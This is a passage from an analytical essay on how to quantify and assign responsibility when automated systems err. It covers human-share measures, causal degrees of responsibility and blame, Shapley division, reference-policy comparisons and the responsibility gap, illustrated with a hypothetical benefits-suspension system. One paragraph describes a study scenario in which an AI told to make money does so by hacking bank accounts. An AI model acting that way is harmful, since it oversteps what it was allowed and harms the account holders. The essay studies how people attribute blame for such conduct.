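In the second experiment, 30 students did the hard version with two strong systems. One gave mistakes the same relative weights as the students' payoffs did. The other had such a cautious threshold that it flagged 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of good ones.

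Douer and Meyer calculated the share an ideal participant would have, measured the share from the students' actual choices, and asked the students how much they had contributed. The last column shows the average of three answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment and task | System | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, hard | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
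| 1, hard | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 1, easier | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 1, easier | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 2, hard | Strong, matching threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 2, hard | Strong, cautious threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across these six conditions, the calculated and measured averages had a correlation of 0.98, which shows that the model predicts where people will contribute more, but not that it predicts how much. In both experiments, students who had the hard task and a strong system with a matching threshold overestimated their own ability and contributed over 30 percentage points more than they should have. In the first experiment, their combined sensitivity was 2.0 and the system's alone was 2.3, so their extra contribution made the results worse, much like the random reviewer's, and they would have done better by just following the light.

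The students' sense of responsibility had a correlation of 0.94 with their measured share. It depended most on how good they thought the system was, and less on their actual contribution. The evidence is limited because most of the students were engineering undergraduates at one university. They also got immediate feedback on a simple task, whereas a caseworker may never find out whether a suspension was right.

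In the second experiment, the two systems were equally good at telling defective items from good ones, and the students had the same task. Only the threshold differed, yet the measured human share went from 43% to 85%. This matters for full automation because, in a workplace, a designer or manager would have chosen that threshold. The calculation would leave that person out, even though their choice changed how much everyone else contributed.

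Observers may judge a person working with a system differently from how that person judges themselves. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) reports another experiment, in which 60 engineering students worked in pairs, one doing the hard version of the task while the other watched. Both groups rated the human share similarly overall, but the students doing the task tended to blame bad outcomes on the system more than on their own limitations, and the observers took too little account of the system's abilities.

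*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) found a sharper disagreement in an Israeli dairy. Sensors there signal when one of 30 milk containers is empty, and an operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a full container is empty. Because nearly 3,900 alerts in the same month are correct, an alert would still be right an estimated 99.8% of the time when the operator suspects a false alarm, so the operator should usually trust the sensor even then. Climbing up to check would have an expected cost of about 748 shekels in lost production, compared with about 11 shekels for ruined milk.

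An ideal operator therefore always presses the button, so the sensor completely determines the action and the human share is zero. Douer and colleagues described a case to five employees in which an operator had followed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator thought the person in the story had little responsibility. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the quality manager, the chief financial officer and a production worker gave similar ratings. The researchers call these answers anecdotal, and five people can't show how managers in general think.

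The supervisor had a point, though, because the operator could have called him before pressing the button, and he had filled the container himself half an hour earlier. The calculation leaves out that option, as well as whoever decided that one sensor with a known fault was enough to start flushing a container.

The dairy operator's share is zero, as it would be in a fully automated flushing system. Similarly, if caseworkers approved everything the benefits model recommended, their share would be zero and would stay at zero after the agency dismissed them. This makes the measure useful for detecting nominal review. Douer and Meyer expect that people whom organisations add to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR will often have a minimal share. But the measure does not capture what changed when the last reviewer left, such as claimants no longer having somebody to call.

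### Looking back at a single decision

A court usually wants to know about one event, while Resp(*Z*) is an average over many. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) presents measures of responsibility for past events. If a person used a system repeatedly, an assessor can apply the original ratio to the records. For a single event, the paper proposes two new measures.

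The first measures how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. It compares three sets of probabilities: what the person should believe from the system's information alone, from their own information alone, and from both together. The human share is larger when the combined belief is closer to the person's own. With *D* as a standard distance between probability distributions (the Jensen–Shannon distance), the share is

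*D*(combined, system only) / [*D*(combined, system only) + *D*(combined, human only)]

In their worked example, a system raises an alarm. Based on the alarm alone, the probability of a real problem is 72%. Based only on what the operator has seen, it is about 1%. Combining the two gives 8%. The distance from this combined result is 0.58 for the system's probability and 0.16 for the operator's, so 79% of the information came from the human.

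The second measure is how reasonable the person's action was. It equals e^*U*(chosen action) divided by e^*U*(best action), where *U* is the expected benefit given what the person knew at the time. The operator ignored the alarm, which was the best choice given an 8% probability of a problem, and so scored 1 even though the alarm turned out to be correct. A bad outcome therefore does not by itself make a decision unreasonable, which is sensible because the forum judging the decision already knows the outcome.

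However, the score for a less-than-best action depends on the units of the payoffs. In the same example, responding to the alarm had an expected benefit of −8.4 and ignoring it 7.6, so responding scored almost exactly 0. If Douer and Meyer had written the payoffs in units ten times as large, the gap of 16 would have been 1.6 and the score would have been 0.20. An assessor would need to set the units before comparing two people's decisions.

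Neither measure helps analyze a fully automated suspension. Douer and Meyer state that the human contribution to the outcome is zero in such cases, as when a car brakes by itself in an emergency, and turn to cases in which a person selected the action. For one wrongly suspended claimant, the retrospective measure would be zero, the same as the average, whatever the agency knew about the model's errors.

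### Counting upstream choices

The human share is zero because Douer and Meyer's model treats the capabilities of the human and the automation as fixed. They acknowledge that developers may share responsibility, and that a threshold can reflect the values of the designers or of the organisation that deploys the system. But once the threshold is chosen, the model includes its effects in the automation's variables, so the contractor that picked the training data and the agency that set the threshold have no share. If the agency lowered the threshold and suspended another 1,000 people a month, the human share would still be zero.

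An obvious repair is to count the upstream choices as human variables, though this extends Douer and Meyer's model beyond what they propose. For the threshold, an assessor could measure how much uncertainty remains when only the claimant's score is known, rather than when the system's output is known. With no reviewer and everything else fixed, that uncertainty comes entirely from the threshold.

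Suppose the agency has two possible thresholds. The strict one suspends 50% of claimants and the lenient one 40%, so the choice decides the outcome for 1,000 of the 10,000 monthly cases. If the agency used each one at random half the time, the remaining uncertainty would be 0.1 bits and the threshold's share would be about 0.10.

Because entropy measures variation, the human share shrinks as the agency's choice of threshold becomes more consistent. If the agency used the strict threshold 99% of the time, the share would fall to about 0.008, and if it always did, the share would be zero. Yet always using the strict threshold would suspend 1,000 more people a month than always using the lenient one, twice the average increase of 500 under the random policy.

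The assessor could instead give equal probability to every threshold the agency might have chosen. The result would then depend on which thresholds the assessor listed. Adding a third option that suspended only 20% of claimants would raise the threshold's share from 0.10 to 0.29, even though the agency's decision was the same. So the assessor would have to justify the list, perhaps with procurement documents or minutes that record which options the agency considered. A counterfactual measure compares the actual choice with a specified alternative. The assessor would have to justify that alternative too, but the choice would not need to vary.

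Different choices require very different data. To measure the threshold's effect, the agency only needs to have kept the scores, since it can apply another cut-off to old cases in minutes. To measure the effect of the training data, the contractor would have to retrain the model on different data and score the same cases again. To measure the effect of the official's authorisation, somebody would need to know what caseworkers would have decided without the system, which probably means having them judge a sample without seeing the model's output. The assessor would also need to find out which claimants were eligible, because otherwise a choice that corrected 300 decisions would count the same as one that made 300 correct decisions wrong.

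Even with all this data, the assessor has to account for how the choices interact. If the official had refused authorisation, neither the model nor the threshold would have affected anyone. The Shapley value is one way to divide a joint effect. It averages what each factor adds to every possible combination of the others. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* applies it to pieces of information. For three upstream choices with two options each, the assessor would have to estimate outcomes for eight combinations.

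Douer and Meyer's assumptions make the extension harder still. The original ratio requires the combined system to be stationary and ergodic, meaning that the probabilities stay the same over time and that a long enough record reveals them. A benefits agency that changes its rules or retrains its model breaks the first condition. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times to see whether the result settles, and testing how sensitive it is to the inputs. That could work for a reviewer who handles hundreds of cases a week, but not for an official who authorises a system once.

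They also assume full knowledge of the characteristics of the human and the automation. In the weapon example, the ideal operator knows exactly how accurate the module is. The students who overrated themselves show how far behaviour can depart from the calculation. An official who approves a system based on the contractor's sales figures may know even less about its accuracy than the students did after 50 practice trials.

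## Measuring responsibility by what would have happened otherwise

Counterfactual measures compare a choice with an alternative, so they can give weight even to a threshold that an agency set once and never changed. Computer scientists developed most of these measures for groups of people or AI agents, but the measures suit the benefit case quite well because they don't require anyone to take part in the individual decision.

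### Causal models and the degree of responsibility

The measures start from a structural causal model, a list of variables with equations showing how each depends on the others. Joseph Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) uses a forest fire as an example. If either lightning or an arsonist's match can start the fire, then fire = max(lightning, match), where 1 means that something happened and 0 means that it did not. If the wood is so wet that it takes both, then fire = min(lightning, match). To find out what would have happened without the match, we set that variable to 0 and recalculate. If lightning struck, there is still a fire under the first equation but not under the second.

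Suppose the benefit system stopped the payments of a claimant who still qualified. A defect in the contractor's model counted one of her jobs twice and raised her score from 60 to 72. The agency had set the threshold at 70, although it had considered 75. The official had authorised the system to run without review, and a caseworker would have let her keep the money. The equation is then

wrongful suspension = min(defect, threshold of 70, authorisation)

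*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. A factor that isn't a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, the outcome already depends on each of the six winning votes, so each of those six voters has degree 1.

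For the first claimant, correcting the defect, raising the threshold or refusing authorisation would each have preserved her payments. *k* is 0 for all three, so the contractor, the agency and the official each score 1. The scores add up to 3, so they are not shares of responsibility. They would help a court decide whether each party had made a difference, but not which party should answer for most of the harm.

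A second claimant also had a true score of 60. The defect added 12 points, and the agency's records office added another 12 by crediting him with someone else's wages. Together the errors raised his score to 84, but either alone would have raised it to 72, which was enough to stop his payments. Correcting one error would have kept his payments going only if the other was corrected too, so *k* is 1 and each error has a responsibility score of 1/2. The contractor's responsibility score is half what it was for the first claimant because the agency also made a mistake, even though the defect is the same.

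With ten such errors, each would score 1/10. In *HANSARD*, a proposed design for investigating harm by groups of AI agents, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) worry that someone could exploit this by spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents until none of them makes a difference alone. They call this attribution laundering. They also argue that the formula no longer applies under a newer definition of cause, because that definition lets an assessor hold other factors at their actual values but not change them, which leaves no changes to count. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use the same definition but keep the grade by counting the factors that have to change together and any that the assessor holds fixed. By this count, the second claimant's two errors would still score 1/2 each.

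Halpern calls the degree of responsibility "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests that 1/2^*k* may sometimes fit better. If there were ten errors, each sufficient on its own, this would give each error a responsibility of 1/512 instead of 1/10. He cites some evidence that people assign responsibility roughly as the original formula does, but Sardianos and colleagues cite a study in which no formal measure consistently matched people's judgements.

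*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which fifty participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. Nobody would have lost anything without both the request and the hacking, so each would have a degree of responsibility of 1. But on average, participants rated the AI 80.4 for causality and 78.4 for blame, and the user only 42.2 and 45. If people judge a benefits model in the same way, they will put most of the blame on a system that cannot explain itself or suffer consequences.

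### What the official should have known

Chockler and Halpern also define a person's degree of blame as their average degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely each seemed. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But if none of them knows who has the bullet and each is equally likely to have it, everyone's degree of blame is 1/10.

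None of the marksmen knows whether his own shot will kill, yet each bears some blame. By the same reasoning, an official who knows only in general that the algorithm makes errors would bear some blame for each wrong decision.

The result depends on which beliefs the assessor uses. If the official thought there was a 10% chance that the model had the defect, the degree of blame for the first claimant's suspension is 0.1, assuming no doubt about the rest of the case. If the contractor had sent a test report that would have made a careful reader 90% sure of the defect, but the official never opened it, the degree of blame based on what the official should have known is 0.9. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its documented side effects, and they expect the lawyers to argue over which beliefs count.

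Neither measure is meant to settle moral blame. Chockler and Halpern note that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that anyone judging his decision morally would also have to consider what else he could have done. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, bring in those alternatives. They start with how much more likely an action made the bad outcome than an alternative would have:

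δ = max(0, *P*(outcome | action) − *P*(outcome | alternative))

They reduce this number if the alternative would have required a greater sacrifice from the person, since we don't usually blame someone for refusing to die to save another. They then take the highest result over all the alternatives. The probabilities are those from before the action, and again they need not be the person's own, since a drunk driver may sincerely have believed that an accident was unlikely. If the contractor promised an error rate of 4% in its brochure, an official who believed it would have expected fewer mistakes than the caseworkers' 5%, and would have a blameworthiness of zero. If a simple test on old cases would have revealed the true rate of 8%, the assessor could use that instead and get 0.03.

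The official could also argue that the result would have been the same without them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a voter who supports a candidate whom the army would install anyway. If the army were certain to succeed, the voter's blameworthiness for the result would be zero. The official could use the same defence if a colleague would certainly have signed the authorisation instead, and the colleague could use it by pointing to the official.

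### Dividing blame within a group

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, try to fix this by assessing the group's blame first. In their example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects that ten others will, so one person's restraint would change almost nothing, and each has almost no blame. But together they could have saved the fish. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore compare what happened with what the members could have achieved by coordinating, and reduce the group's blame according to how hard it would have been to coordinate. The group has little blame if the fishermen share no language, and a lot if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing.

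They then divide the group's blame with the Shapley value. To calculate it, imagine the contributors joining the group one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much the blame rises when each one joins. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets three conditions:

- the shares add up to the whole group's blame;
- renaming the contributors changes nothing;
- a contributor who adds at least as much to every group's blame in one scenario as in another gets at least as large a share in the first.

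The contractor, the agency and the official could each have prevented the suspension in the first claimant's case. If prevention would have been certain and free, whoever joins the group first raises its blame from 0 to 1, and the other two add nothing. Each comes first in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 1/3 of the blame.

For the second claimant, leaving the threshold aside, the contributors are the contractor, the records office and the official. The official could have prevented the suspension without help, while the other two could only have done so together. The official therefore adds 1 in four of the six orders, all except the two in which both others have already joined, and gets 2/3. The contractor and the records office get 1/6 each. This division seems sensible, at least as a measure of who could have prevented the harm.

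The shares can also hide the important difference between a suspension that needed all three causes and one that any of the three would have produced alone. The table compares these two cases and includes the "synergy residual" that Sardianos and colleagues propose for detecting laundering. To calculate it, we take the harm that removing all the contributors would prevent, subtract the sum of the harms that removing each one alone would prevent, and divide the result by the first figure.

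| How the causes combined | Degree of responsibility, each | Shapley share, each | Synergy residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three were necessary | 1 | 1/3 | −2 |
| Any one was sufficient | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The Shapley shares are the same in both rows, although everyone could have prevented the suspension alone in the first row and nobody could in the second. An assessor who reported only the shares would leave out this difference. Some researchers define responsibility as having had a strategy to prevent the outcome, so they would say that nobody is responsible in the second row. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) uses this definition. Jiang and Naumov (2025) note in *Higher-Order Responsibility* that it often leaves nobody responsible for a group decision. They study whether this gap closes if we also look for people who could have prevented the gap itself.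 In the benefit case, that might be a manager who could have given someone the power to stop a suspension.

Group blame may also not always be divisible. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss the philosopher Cooper, who compared it to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination, so that no ingredient contributes a definite part. Joint and several liability sometimes postpones the question of division by letting an injured person recover everything from one defendant, who then has to pursue the others. A claimant would probably prefer that to collecting a third of her rent from each of three parties.

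### The rise in errors over a reference policy

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, apply blameworthiness to the decision to bring a model into work that people used to do by themselves:

blameworthiness = max(0, *P*(error | new policy) − *P*(error | reference policy))

They multiply the result by a discount factor between 0 and 1 that depends on how much cheaper the new policy makes each decision. They don't specify how to calculate the factor, and neither of their case studies uses it.

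Their framework mainly concerns systems in which a model decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. The reference policy is a person deciding every case. To attribute a particular error, they call it inevitable if the person working alone would have made it too, and avoidable otherwise.

| Error | Did the model flag the case? | Who is responsible |
| --- | --- | --- |
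| Inevitable | Yes | The person who decided it |
| Inevitable | No | The model and whoever designed the flagging mechanism |
| Avoidable | No | The model and whoever designed the flagging mechanism |

The middle row is odd, because flagging the case would not have changed the result. Qi and colleagues justify it by a standard of responsible AI that requires a model to always assess whether to flag a case for help. That standard may encourage better flagging, but it means responsibility no longer depends only on what would have happened otherwise.

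In the first case study, the researchers used eighth-grade students' essays about the effects of computers on society. Two people had graded each essay, and the researchers replaced one of them with GPT-4. They measured how well the combined grades agreed with the correct ones using quadratic weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The result was 0.478, which they subtracted from 1 to get a blameworthiness of 0.522. This does not follow their definition, because kappa isn't a probability of error and they compared the result with perfect grading instead of with grading by two people. If two human graders had reached a kappa of 0.7, for example, the difference would have been only about 0.22.

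The second study used a dataset of 5,863 chest X-rays, some of which showed pneumonia. A simple neural network diagnosed the cases it was confident about and flagged the rest. A stronger network, ResNet-18, stood in for the doctor. The F1 score, which combines the share of pneumonia diagnoses that were correct with the share of pneumonia cases that were found, was 0.896 when ResNet-18 worked alone and 0.831 when the two networks worked together. The researchers took the drop of 0.065 as an indication of blameworthiness.

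The combined system made 158 errors. Of these, 2 were inevitable and flagged, 83 were inevitable and unflagged, and 73 were avoidable. Under the rules, the doctor is therefore responsible for 2 errors, and the model and the designers of the flagging mechanism are responsible for the other 156, even though the doctor would also have made 83 of those. The researchers could easily sort the errors this way because their "doctor" was a neural network that they could run on every image. A hospital would have to ask real doctors to reread the X-rays without seeing the model's answers, and they might not give the same diagnosis twice.

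### Extending the score to full automation

Qi and colleagues did not study systems without a human reviewer, so applying their score to the benefit system extends their work. With the former caseworkers as the reference policy, blameworthiness is 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03, which over 10,000 cases comes to the 300 additional errors a month. Unlike a human share of zero, this number changes with the system's performance, and it would fall to 0.01 if the contractor reduced the error rate to 6%.

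The rules for individual errors can also be extended to the benefit system. It never flags a case, so the model and the designer of the flagging mechanism would be responsible for all 800 errors. Since there is no flagging mechanism, the closest equivalent is the decision not to have one, which the senior official made by authorising the system to run without review. The model cannot answer to a forum, so the official is the one left to question. The human share cannot identify such a person, but extending the rules this way places too little responsibility on the contractor if its model was worse than it had promised.

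The figure of 300 is also a net figure. The system's 800 errors and the caseworkers' 500 need not involve the same claimants:

| Overlap between the two sets of errors | Avoidable errors | Caseworkers' errors that the system corrects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete (500 cases) | 300 | 0 |
| As expected by chance (40 cases) | 760 | 460 |
| None | 800 | 500 |

Blameworthiness is 0.03 in every row. But in the middle row, 760 people a month receive a wrong decision that a caseworker would have got right. The system also corrected 460 decisions, but those were about other people and don't help these 760.

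The measure has a bigger problem when the system is more accurate than people. If the contractor reduced the error rate to 2%, the score would be zero, since 0.02 is less than 0.05. It would still be zero if the agency expanded the system to a million cases a month and got 20,000 of them wrong. A score of zero can show that the agency made a reasonable choice overall, but the agency would still owe those 20,000 people an explanation.

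Defining the bad outcome more narrowly helps somewhat. For example, the caseworkers' 500 errors might consist of 100 wrongful suspensions and 400 payments to people who no longer qualified, while a new system makes 400 errors, of which 300 are wrongful suspensions and 100 are wrongful payments. The system scores zero for errors in general but 0.02 for wrongful suspensions, which means 200 more people a month lose money they need. An assessor should probably calculate the two types of error separately, because leaving a claimant unable to pay the rent is a more serious harm than overpaying from the treasury.

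By contrast, the discount for saved costs lowers the score. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner multiply the score by (*N* − extra cost)/*N*, where *N* is a number larger than the cost of any alternative, and a larger *N* makes cost matter less. If the caseworkers cost $500,000 a month and the system costs $100,000, the extra cost of keeping the caseworkers is $400,000. With *N* at $1 million, the score falls from 0.03 to 0.018, and with *N* at $600,000 it falls to 0.01. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the size of the reduction is somewhat subjective. Their discount makes sense when someone would have died under the alternative, but here the agency keeps the savings and the claimants are harmed by the errors. If an assessor applies a discount at all, they should report the undiscounted score next to the discounted one.

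### Choosing the reference policy

The score depends heavily on the comparison. The table keeps the benefit system's error rate at 8% and changes only the reference policy.

| Reference policy | Its error rate | Blameworthiness | Additional errors a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older software | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Caseworkers | 5% | 0.03 | 300 |
| An improved model | 2% | 0.06 | 600 |
| Perfect decisions | 0% | 0.08 | 800 |

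The agency would presumably prefer the first row, and a claimant's lawyer the last. Researchers don't agree on a standard either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures harm against a default decision, while Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare a group's behaviour with the best joint policy it could have followed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule of taking the highest score over all available alternatives seems the best protection against someone picking the comparison that suits them. It would exclude perfect decisions, which were never available, and include the improved model only if the agency could have had it at the time. The assessor would still have to find out which alternatives were available.

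Once full automation has replaced the caseworkers, their 5% error rate becomes outdated as the rules and the claimants change. After a few years, nobody can say with any confidence how the caseworkers would have done on the current cases. An agency that wants to keep the comparison would need regular samples of independent human decisions.

### Choosing the contributors

An assessor also decides whose choices to include. Halpern gives the example of a drunk 18-year-old who dies in a car crash. Most people would blame the drinking, but a road engineer might look at the sharp curve and a politician at the legal drinking age. Halpern considers it an advantage that each can build a suitable model, since they can fix different things. This flexibility is less of an advantage when the people building the model are also trying to avoid blame.

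Shapley shares are especially sensitive to how the assessor lists the contributors. If the assessor treats the agency and its official as one contributor to the first claimant's suspension, the contractor's share is 1/2. Listing them separately reduces it to 1/3, and adding a ministry that could have blocked the project reduces it to 1/4, although the contractor has done nothing different. The contractor's degree of responsibility is 1 in all three cases.

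Whether something counts as a cause also depends on which options the model includes. Halpern discusses two companies that discharge 15 and 13 units of waste when 14 are enough to cause injury. The second company's waste is a cause if the first could have discharged 4 units, but not if the first could only discharge 15 units or nothing. Similarly, the agency's threshold is a cause of the first claimant's suspension only if the model includes a possible threshold of at least 72. An assessor who considered only 70 and 71 would conclude that the threshold made no difference.

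The contractor's part can be examined in more detail. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) treats the stages of a model's development as the contributors and defines a stage's effect as the difference in performance between the actual model and one that skipped that stage. This comparison could show whether the contractor's original training or a later update produced the defect, but it would not cover what the agency did with the model afterwards.

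### Does the Shapley value blame those who do the most?

Qi and colleagues object that the Shapley value may assign more blame to those who contribute more to a task. Suppose the agency automated 9,000 cases and the system got 4% wrong (360 errors), while caseworkers decided the other 1,000 and got 10% wrong (100 errors). If each side could have avoided all of its own errors, the Shapley value assigns 78% of the blame to the automated side because it handled far more cases, even though it was more accurate.

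However, this result depends on comparing both sides with a standard of no errors. If the standard were an error rate of 5%, the automated side would have no excess errors and the caseworkers would have 50, so the caseworkers would get all the blame. Friedenberg and Halpern's version counts what people could have prevented at a reasonable cost, not how much work they did, so the objection applies less to it than to a simple count of errors.

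A contributor with more power to prevent harm gets more blame. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) consider two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction and both fail to brake. The first would have had an 80% chance of stopping and the second 40%. Even if both had braked, there would still have been a 12% chance of a crash (0.2 × 0.6), so they divide only the remaining 0.88, assigning 0.64 to the first car and 0.24 to the second. No human makes a decision at the junction, so the calculation works under full automation, but it assigns responsibility only to the cars, and someone would still have to work out who answers for each of them.

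Triantafyllou and colleagues found a more serious problem with the incentives that the Shapley value creates. A member of a group can receive more blame after switching to a policy that improves the group's results, so a contractor could improve its model and receive a larger share of the blame. The Banzhaf index, which gives every possible group equal weight, can assign more total blame than there was harm to explain. The researchers propose a method that avoids both problems but leaves some of the blame unassigned.

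They also suggest that nobody should receive more blame just because the assessor lacks information about what they did. This protects innocent people, but it might also benefit a contractor that refused to release its test results. Du and Chen deal with missing evidence by reporting a range. In their system, deleting a record can widen the range but cannot remove its upper end, and the system lists the missing records and who wrote them.

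### Adding duties

Du and Chen argue that causation alone isn't enough for a verdict. Following the law of negligence, they separate four questions: what duty each party had, whether the party breached it, whether the breach made a difference, and how much harm resulted. A party can therefore cause harm without having done anything wrong, or breach a duty without affecting the outcome.

They tested this on groups of language models that solved school mathematics problems together, with deliberately introduced faults. Measured against the correct degrees of responsibility, their method had an error of 0.159, compared with 0.223 for the Shapley value and 0.589 for a language model asked to name a culprit. Without duties, their method's error was 0.408. But the correct degrees were themselves adjusted for duties, so the test favoured a method that used the same definitions. With the smallest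 of the three models they tried, the Shapley value did better, with an error of 0.041 against 0.111 for their method.

When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the duties, the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. In the benefit example, the contractor would be in breach if its contract capped the error rate at 5%, but not if it allowed up to 10%, even though the same model stopped the same people's payments. If the contract allowed 10%, a court would want to ask the agency why it had accepted that figure.

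## Tracing responsibility to designers, buyers and authorising officials

If asked about the system's 8% error rate, the agency might say the contractor had never let it examine the model. The contractor might say nobody can predict what a model trained on past cases will do with each new one. If both are telling the truth, it can seem that nobody is responsible for the money claimants wrongly lost. Philosophers have argued about this possibility for more than twenty years, mostly by asking what each person controlled and knew.

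### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He started from the common view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and knew, or could have known, the relevant facts. The maker of an ordinary machine usually meets both conditions. But a machine that keeps learning after its release changes its own rules in response to what it encounters, and Matthias argued that its maker cannot predict its later behaviour even in principle. The operator can't predict it either, and may not be able to step in. The machine can't take the blame instead, because it is not a person. Matthias concluded that society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

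Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who are clearly trying to surrender, and asked who could be blamed. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could choose wrong targets, and the more autonomous it is, the less they control what it does. The commander sent the weapon but did not choose the target, though military law has its own doctrine for commanders. The weapon cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, so he considered it wrong to use such weapons.

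If Sparrow is right, though, anyone who knowingly sends such a weapon has already done something wrong, and can be held responsible for that decision even if they could not have predicted the attack. The same applies to an official who authorises a benefit system knowing that nobody will be responsible for its errors.

Matthias's argument fits the benefit system best if the model keeps learning. If the contractor trains the model once and doesn't update it, the same record always produces the same score. The contractor can run it on 10,000 old cases and find that it gets about 8% of them wrong before the model stops any payments. If the model retrained itself every month on its own decisions, the agency might learn little from a January test about how the model would perform in June, although the agency would still have chosen to let it retrain.

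Knowing the error rate seems enough to make the official answerable for accepting it, although neither the official nor the contractor can name next month's 800 claimants in advance, even with a fixed model. We don't usually demand that much knowledge. A drug company that knows one patient in a thousand will have a dangerous reaction has to justify selling the drug, even though it can't name those patients. But knowing the error rate would not be enough to blame the official for an unusual defect, such as a job that the model counted twice, if no reasonable test would have found it. There may be a real gap in responsibility in such cases, but it covers far fewer than 800 people a month.

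### Designers who leave no room for others

Martin holds designers accountable when they shut other people out of a decision, which offers one reply to Matthias. A developer may be unable to predict a particular score, but decides how large a part other people can play once the algorithm is in use. The developer controls that choice and makes it knowingly, so the choice satisfies both of Matthias's conditions.

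In the benefit case, it is less obvious who the designer is. The contractor's model only produces a number. The agency connected that number to the payment system, and the official decided that nobody would look at the file before the system acted on it. If the contractor also supplied a screen on which caseworkers could have seen and corrected the results, Martin's reasoning applies to the agency, because the agency excluded people from the decision. It applies to the contractor if the contractor sold a closed system that stopped payments by itself and gave no reasons. An assessor could probably find out which from the contract and the software's settings.

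Contractors often argue that they only make a tool. Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* (2026) discusses a lawsuit against Workday, whose software employers use to screen job applications. Applicants allege that Workday discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday argued that the anti-discrimination statutes did not cover it because it was a software vendor. In July 2024 the court let much of the case continue, because employers had plausibly delegated part of their hiring to software that recommended some candidates and rejected others. The court has not decided whether Workday discriminated, but the ruling suggests that a supplier may lose this defence if its product does work that a decision-maker used to do.

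### A buyer who could not inspect the model

Suppose the contractor called the model a trade secret and refused to show the agency how it worked. The agency then knew that it understood very little about the model. It could have asked the contractor to run the model on old cases, which would have shown the error rate without disclosing how the model worked. If the contractor refused that too, the agency could have kept its caseworkers. A court can reasonably ask an agency why it bought a model it could not inspect or test.

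Mukherjee and Chang also treat a buyer's choice of a flawed tool as a separate breach. Their example is SafeRent, which scores rental applicants for landlords. Applicants with government housing vouchers alleged that the score disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants by giving too much weight to credit history and failing to account properly for the rent the vouchers guaranteed. SafeRent settled the case. Under Mukherjee and Chang's analysis, SafeRent is responsible for the design, and a landlord who used the score despite a foreseeable risk of discrimination was separately negligent.

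This answer works less well if the buyer had no real choice or the contractor lied. If a ministry had ordered every agency to use the model, the agency would have lacked control, and the court should question the ministry. If an official asked for test results and the contractor supplied false ones showing a 4% error rate, the official did roughly what we could expect, so most of the blame for the authorisation belongs to the contractor.

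An official who had no way of knowing about a system's errors when it started in January may have had plenty of evidence by June, because claimants had complained and some had won their appeals. An assessor should therefore look at the decision to keep the system running as well as the decision to start it.

### Responsibility of the organisation

Sometimes an organisation's members together have all the necessary knowledge, but no single member does. A clerk at the agency may know that employers sometimes report the same job twice, while a programmer knows that the model counts each report as a separate job. Neither realises that claimants will lose money. American courts have faced this problem in corporate criminal cases. Mukherjee and Chang cite a 1987 ruling involving the Bank of New England, in which an appeals court treated the employees' combined knowledge as the company's own.

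The agency can also do things the clerk and the programmer can't do alone, such as compare complaints from different offices, pay for an audit and switch the system off. It will still exist after the official who signed the authorisation has retired. So there are good reasons to hold the agency responsible even if no employee had enough knowledge or control to deserve much blame.

A fine on a public agency comes out of public money, perhaps even money for benefits, and the people who chose the system may barely notice it. Holding the agency responsible can also be a way to avoid asking who did what. A court that wants an explanation still needs a person to give one, preferably someone who took part in the decision.

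### Gaps as institutional choices

Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on human choices, not on the technology's complexity. People decide on the responsibility practices for a machine, including who must test it and who must answer when it fails.

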